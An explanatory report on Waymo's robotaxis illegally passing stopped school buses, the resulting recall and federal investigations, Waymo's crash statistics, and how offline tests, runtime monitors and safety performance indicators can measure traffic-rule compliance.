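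The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that an NHTSA official asked the company on 24 November whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

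On 3 December, NHTSA sent Waymo a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to convert the number of violations into a rate. It also asked how Waymo detects stopped buses, how Waymo monitors compliance with their signals, and when a remote assistant may tell a car to proceed.

Waymo's Safety Board had decided on a recall the day before, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company filed the recall on 10 December, which put the defect and its remedy on the official record. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated, so none had to go to a workshop.

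### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The violations continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, describes one of them in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The violation took place in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight.

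A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, so traffic from both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car approaching the bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus from behind.

The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from elsewhere. While it waited, another human-driven car passed the bus. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

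The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but its account points to a different failure from the one in the recall report. The car stopped, requested help and acted on a wrong answer, whereas the car in the recall report moved off after determining that it was in the way. Correcting the priority between two driving rules would not prevent the failure the NTSB describes.

The difference also matters for the design of a monitor. If a monitor treated the assistant's answer as fact, the bus rule would no longer apply, and the monitor would log no violation. A monitor that kept its own reading of the lights and stop arms could flag the disagreement, and a guard could hold the car until someone checked again. But remote assistants exist partly to release cars that have misread a scene, so a guard that never let them overrule its reading could leave a car waiting behind a parked bus with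 no signals on.

The bus's cameras provided a check independent of both the car and the assistant. They can record an illegal pass even if the car never detects the signals. However, they cover only buses that have them, and a count of violations leaves out the times Waymo cars stopped correctly.

By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, four more than in its November letter, according to Education Week (2026). Four incidents in the nearly nine weeks since NHTSA's email about that letter is about one every two weeks, compared with 1.5 a week before. The drop suggests that the update helped, but the period included school holidays, and the number of encounters is unknown. Atlanta's total rose from six to nine.

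### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, replacing its earlier investigation. A recall query examines whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate. It can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

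NHTSA says that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the software fix, but it has not published the total. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public filing lists eight citations from Austin but treats the manufacturer's count and the overall count as confidential.

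The earlier documents give a rough minimum for the number of incidents after 17 November. If NHTSA counted the first known event and the 12 events that led to citations, at least 13 incidents came before that date, so at least 14 must have come after it for the later ones to be the majority. The increases that Austin and Atlanta had reported by January account for only about seven of those. The rest would have to come from later months, other places or Waymo's own records.

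The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. The query came almost a year later, after roughly 37 weeks excluding school holidays. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, the weekly rate could have fallen by about three quarters and there would still have been as many incidents after the fix as before it.

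The fleet was also driving more. Quartz (2026) reported in July 2026 that the fleet had driven over 220 million miles through March, and Waymo reports 271.3 million through the end of June. The difference works out to nearly four million miles a week, about twice NHTSA's estimate for October 2025. More driving would bring more encounters with school buses, so the rate per encounter may have fallen further than the weekly rate.

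Some of the incidents in NHTSA's later count may also have been legal. In its December letter, the agency asked about any pass of a bus that was preparing to load passengers or finishing loading them, as well as passes with the stop arm out. The later count may use the same definition.

These calculations show only that NHTSA's statement is compatible with a partly successful fix, not that the fix was adequate. Even if the rate fell sharply, a car could still repeatedly pass buses under conditions that engineers could identify and correct. Violations per encounter, before and after the update, would be much better evidence than the share of incidents in each period.

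*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. The company also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

The absence of citations is encouraging, because the districts had shown they would report violations. But violations can go uncited, as Waymo's first known event did, and schools were closed for part of the period. The reply also implies that citations continued until March, about four months after Waymo updated every car.

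### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's crash statistics are much better than its school bus record. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using 271.3 million miles that the cars drove with no one at the wheel through June 2026. They drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
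| **Serious injury or death** | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| **Any reported injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

For serious injuries, the percentages correspond to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the 93 expected. All these figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

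The Waymo data come from the crash reports that NHTSA requires of companies operating automated driving systems. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. It covers passenger vehicles in the same areas and excludes freeways. Waymo adjusts it for location, because crash risk varies within a city and Waymo's cars drive more in some parts than others.

Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of them. If Waymo does this by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the human rates for those outcomes are probably too low.

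The human benchmark strongly affects the comparison between cities. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86) are fairly close. Its reported advantage is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles, largely because the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. A reader who saw only the percentages could conclude that the cars perform very differently in the two cities.

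An overall reduction can also hide differences between types of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and the figures do not show how many of them the Waymo car caused.

In a September 2026 post, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury. It calculated that number by subtracting actual injury crashes from expected ones and assuming one injured person per crash. In describing its method, however, Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison between human and automated driving data exists. Quartz adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to other roads.

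Despite these limits, the differences are too large for modest errors in the benchmark to reverse. The statistics are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate, but almost no evidence about whether they follow the school bus rule, because the known violations did not cause crashes.

The fault in the August release had no effect on the crash statistics, but Waymo linked 12 citations to the release. They fell within about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. That is roughly 0.8 citations per million miles, slightly more than the fleet's normal rate in the table of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

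The comparison also has a smaller gap because it includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, to match how police records count vehicles. If a Waymo car illegally passed a bus and another driver crashed while avoiding the Waymo car, these figures would omit the crash even if Waymo had reported it to NHTSA.

### Whether a better average is enough

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The company uses this kind of comparison to argue that its cars should stay on the road. If they injure fewer people overall, taking them off the road at school times could cause harm, because human drivers would presumably make some of the same journeys. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five did in the Austin incident.

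Waymo also argues in the recall report that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people because all its sensors were working. This makes a collision less likely than if the car had failed to detect that the bus had stopped. But the law requires drivers to remain stopped so that a child's safety does not depend on a driver noticing the child in time.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough. Overall risk can fall while risk to particular people, such as pedestrians, rises, and a better average does not excuse driving that would be negligent in a human. On this view, a company has to correct a recurring dangerous behaviour even if its overall safety record is excellent.

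The school bus case supports their argument in two ways. First, the risk fell on a small group, children at bus stops, and harm to them could disappear in a total that covers every kind of crash. If one of Waymo's cars had seriously injured a child at a school bus, the company's count of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 95% to 93%. The overall comparison would still look excellent, although the fault would plainly have needed correcting.

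Second, a software defect can affect a whole fleet. Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. A human driver who ignores a stop arm affects one vehicle, while a faulty release can make thousands of cars respond in the same way under the same conditions. One correction can also reach all of them, which is a reason to look for recurring violations early, since each may be easy to fix once engineers know its cause.

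Waymo's conduct suggests that it at least partly agrees. Its Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided on a recall. Peña said that high standards include recognising when the cars' behaviour should be better. The remaining dispute is mostly about what should happen while a fault persists. Austin ISD wanted the cars off the road during the relevant hours until Waymo could ensure they would obey the law, but Waymo chose to keep operating and update the software.

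That choice requires more evidence than the crash record. Pausing the fleet for a few hours on school days would give up only part of its safety benefit and would remove most of its encounters with school buses. Comparing these effects requires knowing how many crashes Waymo prevents during those hours, how often its cars pass a stopped bus, and how dangerous each pass is. Waymo has published detailed crash rates, but supporting its claim to outperform human drivers around school buses would require knowing how often its cars and human drivers pass stopped buses per encounter.

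Average safety and rule compliance therefore need separate evidence. Waymo's injury record shows a large reduction in serious crashes, which remains important despite the bus violations. Answering NHTSA's questions about whether the cars now stay stopped for a bus, and if not, why, requires other evidence.

### What companies must report to the US regulator

NHTSA's Standing General Order, the main federal reporting requirement for automated driving systems, covers crashes. Companies must report even crashes that cause only minor damage. They may also have to report a crash in which nothing touched their vehicle, if the vehicle allegedly contributed to it. The order does not require a report when a car illegally passes a school bus without contributing to a crash.

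According to Waymo (2025), the order's third amendment took effect after 16 June 2025. In its December 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA still separates incidents that are reportable under the order from those that are not. For non-reportable incidents, it requests video from at least 30 seconds before the "potential traffic safety law violation" to at least 30 seconds after.

Two investigations show the effect of this difference. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation because of a mandatory crash report, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The school bus investigation began with media reports, although Waymo's field monitoring had recorded a violation on 22 September.

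NHTSA can still learn of violations without a crash in other ways. A manufacturer must file a report when it decides a safety defect exists, as Waymo did in December. NHTSA can also demand information during an investigation, with civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond. But both depend on someone first recognising a pattern. Waymo filed its recall report 11 weeks after the first known event.

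A duty to report every detected violation would give regulators earlier warning, but it could discourage companies from looking for violations. A company with a sensitive monitor would report more violations than one with a poor monitor, even if its cars drove better. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every company to use the same rule definitions and to report how many times each rule applied. NHTSA has already asked Waymo how many times the rule for school buses applied.

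## What offline tests and runtime monitors can each establish

Developers choose how often a rule applies in an offline test, whereas a runtime monitor has to wait until the vehicle meets a school bus. The two methods also differ in other ways:

| | Offline test | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Situations covered** | Whatever developers record, design or generate, including dangerous ones | Whatever the vehicles meet on their routes |
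| **Ground truth** | Exact in simulation, but only about the simulated world | Limited to what the sensors detect, unless people review recordings |
| **Repeating a result** | Easy with the same software and settings | Impossible, though engineers can reconstruct the encounter |
| **Comparing systems** | Fair if all of them face the same scenes | Difficult, because routes and monitors differ |
| **Harm before detection** | None | Possible, because the violation happens in traffic |
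| **Gaming** | Training on the test's scenes or scoring formula | Choosing lenient thresholds or an insensitive monitor |
| **Cost** | A simulator, scenarios and computing time | A small computer in each vehicle, data storage, reviewers and a fleet on the road |

A simulation can repeat a dangerous situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a bus, a thousand times without anyone getting hurt. But an offline test contains only situations that someone recorded or thought of, or that a program generated. Waymo's testing before release missed its school bus fault, which appeared within weeks on the road. A runtime monitor is also limited, because it checks only the rules that someone has written down.

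The hardest problem for a monitor is the lack of ground truth. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Engineers would like to monitor the probability that the car fails to detect the pedestrian, but the car can't measure this directly while driving. They can use substitutes, such as how much several perception models disagree, or conditions that affect perception (weather, time of day and speed). These can show that the car is likely to be missing things, but not that it has just missed a particular pedestrian.

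Offline tests and runtime monitors can also be gamed in different ways. A developer can train a planner on a benchmark's scoring formula, as some do with NAVSIM's, while an operator can loosen a monitor's thresholds. If the school bus rule counted a car as stopped below 2 m/s rather than 0.2 m/s, a car could creep past the bus at walking pace without the monitor recording a violation.

Storage is a large part of a monitor's cost. Aslam and colleagues cite a figure of 426 gigabytes per kilometre for a Waymo car travelling at 24 km/h, or about 2.8 gigabytes a second. At 426 gigabytes per kilometre, a fleet driving two million miles a week would produce about 1.4 billion gigabytes. One-minute clips of 200 school bus encounters would take about 34,000 gigabytes. Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep only the recordings that a monitor selects, but then there may be no recording of a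 violation that the monitor misses.

### How many encounters are enough

Bench2Drive has an average of five routes for each kind of scenario. If a system breaks a rule in 1% of encounters, the chance that five test scenes show no violation is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the violation rate after a clean record. If the true rate is p, the chance of no violation in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

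p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well once n is above about 30. Any rate higher than this bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

| Encounters without a violation | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1% | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 95% | 45% |
| **20** | 82% | 14% |
| **200** | 13% | 1.5% |
| **300** | 5% | 1.0% |
| **3,000** | Almost zero | 0.1% |

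Five clean scenes are therefore compatible with a system that breaks the rule almost half the time.

The best-known use of this calculation is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. They asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Their formula is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

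where n is the number of miles without a failure, C is the required confidence and R is the probability of completing one mile without a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

If deaths do occur, about 96 are needed to estimate their rate to within 20%. At the death rate of human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Google's whole fleet had 55 cars when Kalra and Paddock did their study. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

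Fleets have since grown enough to make 275 million miles practical. At its recent pace of nearly four million miles a week, Waymo would cover that distance in about 16 months, but 8.8 billion miles would still take more than 40 years.

Measuring how often cars break traffic rules takes far less driving than measuring how often they kill someone, because violations are much more common. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week, NHTSA's estimate for Waymo in October 2025, would have 200 encounters. If it broke the law in 1% of them, it would average about two violations a week, though about one week in eight would have none.

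Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 clean encounters, or a week and a half of driving, while showing that it is below 0.01% would take 30,000, or almost three years.

These figures assume that the monitor detects every violation. If it detects only a share d of them, the upper bound on the violation rate after n encounters with no detected violations is about 3/(d·n). With a detection rate of 40%, 300 such encounters would show only that the violation rate is below 2.5%. False alarms inflate the measured rate, and when violations are rare, they can outnumber the real violations.

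### Repeated situations and software updates

The 3/n bound assumes that encounters are independent and that each has the same chance of a violation. Systematic violations make this assumption doubtful. For example, TrafficSignBench's 200 scenes for each type of scenario come from only 20 maps. If a planner's behaviour depended only on the map, the 200 scenes would contain no more information than 20, and the upper bound after no violations would be 14% instead of 1.5%. Road encounters can repeat too, since a car may meet the same bus at the same stop every school morning.

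The bound also applies only to the mix of encounters that produced it. A violation rate of 1% could mean that a planner fails at random once in a hundred encounters, or that it always fails on one road layout that makes up 1% of them. In the second case, a fleet in a city without that layout would never break the rule, but would start breaking it after expanding to a city that has the layout.

A software update restarts the count of encounters, because the new version may behave differently in the same encounter. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At one encounter every 10,000 miles, the system would have had about 10,000 encounters by then. Even if all of them had been lawful, which would put an upper bound of 0.03% on the violation rate, they would have provided no evidence about the fault introduced in the August release.

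Frequent updates therefore limit what road data can show. If a company released new software every eight weeks, each version would have about 1,600 encounters, and the lowest possible upper bound would be 0.19%. Engineers could argue that evidence from an older version still applies if an update leaves the relevant software unchanged, but this argument can be risky. In the August release, a change to prediction caused violations through a separate feature.

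### Estimating rare violations with fewer simulations

Simulation makes encounters much easier to produce, but ordinary random sampling still wastes most runs when violations are rare. Adaptive splitting concentrates on the runs that come close to a violation. Innes and Ramamoorthy tested it on a four-second lane change in which a car travelling at 20 m/s has to avoid a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead while two other vehicles merge. Only the sensor errors differ between runs, and they are generated by a statistical model based on how a real lidar detector performed on recorded scenes.

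The method starts with 250 runs. In each round, it discards the 25 with the largest margins, replaces them with copies of randomly chosen remaining runs, and simulates each copy again from the moment its margin first fell below a cutoff. The cutoff then drops, and the rounds continue until it reaches zero, where violations begin.

Each round keeps 90% of the runs, so after m rounds the estimated probability of a violation is 0.9ᵐ times the share of the final runs that break the rule. Estimating a probability of 0.005% takes about 94 rounds, or some 2,600 full and partial runs. Ordinary sampling would take 20,000 full runs to produce one violation on average.

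| Rule | Probability from 100,000 ordinary runs | Estimate from 250 ordinary runs | Estimate from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep a safe distance** | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.88% |
| **Do not brake unnecessarily** | 0.20% | 0% | 0.15% |
| **Do not impede the traffic flow** | 0.36% | 0% | 0.47% |
| **Do not drive faster than traffic to the left** | 0.0048% | 0% | 0.035% |

Splitting produced good estimates for the first three rules, but comparing it with 250 ordinary runs overstates its advantage. By the same calculation, it needed about 1,700 full and partial runs for the braking rule, and that many ordinary runs would be expected to include three or four violations. Its estimate for the rarest rule, where the method should help most, was about seven times too high, and the stated uncertainty was five times as large as the estimate. The method was also sensitive to how many runs it discarded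 in each round.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to this lane change, in which the other vehicles always start in the same places and react the same way. The result also depends on how well the simulator and sensor model match reality.

### Searching for as many violations as possible

Other methods try to find violations without estimating how often they occur. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to generate scenarios that make the Apollo driving system break Chinese traffic law in the CARLA simulator. The network learned from 12,800 scenarios generated by an older search tool, LawBreaker. Its reward depends on how far the rule is broken and on a risk weight, which a language model assigns based on how severe and how common it rates that type of violation. A second network predicts the reward during training, so not every candidate has to be simulated.

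ROMAN produced violations of all 81 legal clauses in the test. LawBreaker missed between four and nine clauses at each of four types of junction, and a newer tool called ABLE missed up to three. At junctions of two-way roads, ROMAN's scenarios averaged 6.41 violations, compared with 5.94 for ABLE and 4.11 for LawBreaker. Only ROMAN made Apollo enter a congested junction when it should have waited outside.

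Some of the violations may be lawful driving. One clause permits vehicles to turn right on red if they don't obstruct anyone. Its formula requires the car to move once the way is clear, so a car that waits for green would break the formula but not the clause as quoted. Another clause permits a car that has already passed the stop line to proceed on yellow. People therefore need to check what each formula requires before treating 81 out of 81 as 81 faults in Apollo.

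Simulated traffic usually follows a script or a simple model, so it may not reproduce what happens when two automated cars keep reacting to each other. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents *EVITA*, a search tool that puts several copies of the driving system on the same road. In one example, an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle but collides with a second automated car that has the same starting point and destination as the scripted one.

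EVITA favours scenarios in which cars often change their plans, and in varied ways, because of another car, a traffic light or a sign. It also favours scenarios with fewer cars, which makes failures easier to understand. Although it doesn't search for collisions directly, it produced 53 collisions of 14 kinds between Apollo cars on a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California. DoppelTest, which does search directly for collisions and rule violations, produced 30 collisions of four kinds. EVITA also found more speeding and traffic light violations, and slightly more stop sign violations.

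This suggests that searching for varied behaviour can uncover more kinds of failure than searching for failures alone. However, the Apollo comparison used only one map, and human drivers may not react as another copy of Apollo would.

EVITA took 76 to 92 seconds to generate and run each Apollo scenario. At that pace, one machine could simulate 300 school bus encounters in about seven hours. Under the assumption above, a fleet would need to drive three million miles to have that many.

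### Why a search does not give a road frequency

ROMAN's average of 6.41 violations per scenario is not an estimate of how often Apollo breaks the law, because the search selects scenarios for their violations. A violation rate on the road depends on two things:

road rate = Σ (share of encounters in situation i) × (chance of a violation in situation i)

A search can find situations in which a planner is likely to break a rule, but it provides no evidence about how often those situations occur. Suppose a search finds that a planner always passes a school bus when a delivery van hides the stop arm. If a van hides the arm in one encounter in 1,000, the fault adds 0.1 percentage points to the violation rate, but at one encounter in 50 it adds two points. Engineers need road data to learn the actual frequency, although they can fix the fault without it.

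Finding more violations can make an estimate of their probability worse. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared splitting with a method that learns to make violations more common, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. As the method learned, it found more violations of the traffic flow rule, but its estimate of their probability fell. The final estimate was about 4 in a billion billion, while the true value was 0.36%. The method had apparently concentrated on a small set of very unlikely failures.

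A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. The 3/n bound does not apply, because the search did not draw its scenarios at random from what vehicles encounter on the road.

### Running the same checker at every stage

Developers can combine offline tests and runtime monitors by using the same rule checker in both. They can run it in simulation on many versions of an encounter before anyone is at risk. They can also run it silently in a real vehicle, without affecting the driving. When it is used on the road, its results can be logged or sent to a guard that can intervene.

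Simulation and road results are easier to compare when both use the same formula and thresholds. If the simulation counted a car as stopped below 0.2 m/s and the road monitor used 0.5 m/s, the road results could look better only because of the looser threshold. Even with the same definitions, the input data would differ. Engineers could measure the effect of that difference by running the checker twice on the same drive, once with the car's own perception data and once with labels from people who had watched the recording. Violations that appear only with the human labels are ones the checker missed because of errors in the car's perception.

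Running a guard silently lets engineers measure its false alarms before it can brake the car. They can also run a new planner silently while the released planner drives. If the new planner plans to pass a school bus, the checker can flag the plan without the car carrying it out. But this test has the same weakness as an open-loop test, because the new planner's choices never affect where the car goes next.

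When the checker finds a violation on the road, engineers can turn it into a regression test, which every later software version must pass. They first confirm from the recording that the violation was real, then rebuild the encounter in simulation and run the old software on it. If the old software obeys the rule, the reconstruction has left out whatever caused the violation. Once the simulation reproduces the violation, they can vary the distance, timing and road layout so that a correction has to work in more than one scene.

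In the master's thesis *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) designed a process in which central analysis of a fleet's data leads to software updates. Selva Kumar's software exports hazardous encounters in OpenSCENARIO, a common format for simulated scenarios, so that engineers can replay them. In tests with two driving systems in the CARLA simulator, it identified tailgating and inconsistent estimates of the car's own position, but it also raised false alarms and missed some hazards. In one scene, both driving systems failed to detect a bicycle, so comparing their outputs could not have revealed the error.

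### Safety performance indicators

A regression test deals with one violation at a time. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, also requires companies to check whether violations undermine their overall argument for safety, known as a safety case. A safety case is a structured set of claims, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

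ANSI/UL 4600 links the safety case to road data through safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a post that credits Aaron Kane as a co-author, explains that each indicator has a measured value, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. A measurement without a threshold, such as a camera's rate of missed detections, is not a safety performance indicator.

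An indicator can also need data from the whole fleet, which a runtime monitor lacks because it checks only one vehicle. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass a school bus in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. If the fleet has 200 encounters a week, the claim allows about one violation a year, so a single violation would not disprove it. Two in the same week would be strong evidence against it, because the chance of that in any given week would be only about 1 in 5,000 if the claim were true.

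*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes, from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of serious harm before it happens. The standard does not allow companies to rely on lagging indicators alone. Illegal school bus passes could be a leading indicator for injuries to children, since nearly all such passes end without a crash.

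UL 4600 also requires companies to record which version of the software or hardware produced the data, and to consider whether an update calls for different indicators. These requirements help prevent companies from counting encounters from before an update as evidence about the new version. When an indicator crosses its threshold, a company can update the software or restrict how the fleet operates, for example by lowering speeds, keeping vehicles out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet.

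Ratiu and colleagues also describe how the process can fail. A claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, and a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. Engineers may take too long to find the cause, or the response may come too late. The researchers propose additional indicators to detect such failures. One would raise an alert if a serious loss occurred without warning from the lower-level indicators. This would expose a gap in the monitoring, but only after the loss.

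### Whether the feedback reduces violations

The Connected Dependability Cage, which has two monitors that check perception, is a small road example of the loop from detection to retraining. Aslam and colleagues tested it on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a poster of a car on a box in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model detected no vehicle. The Function Monitor detected this mismatch as the box came within a safety zone around the vehicle, and triggered an emergency stop.

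In another test, a person lay in the road, a posture missing from the training data. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the scene, stopped the vehicle and recorded the data. After the researchers retrained the perception model with that recording, it recognised the person, and the monitor no longer flagged the scene or triggered an emergency stop.

This shows that a recording from a monitor can correct a perception error. It is weak evidence that the loop makes driving safer, because the second test used much the same scene as the first. The absence of an alarm shows only that the scene had become familiar. Whether the car would now stop for the person depends on the planner. Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative, and they did not test traffic rules or the planned switch to a simpler perception system.

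The evidence is better for individual steps than for the whole loop. Monitors in real vehicles have detected violations, and in simulation, training planners on lawful drives or penalising violations has made them follow the rules more often. Waymo completed the loop on public roads, but without encounter counts, outsiders can't measure how much its correction helped.

A company could test a correction by installing it in half the fleet first and comparing violations per encounter between the two halves. If the correction cut the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, engineers would need about 4,700 encounters with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 encounters a week across the fleet, the test would take 47 weeks. If the correction eliminated violations, 300 encounters without a violation would be enough to show that the rate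 had fallen below 1%.
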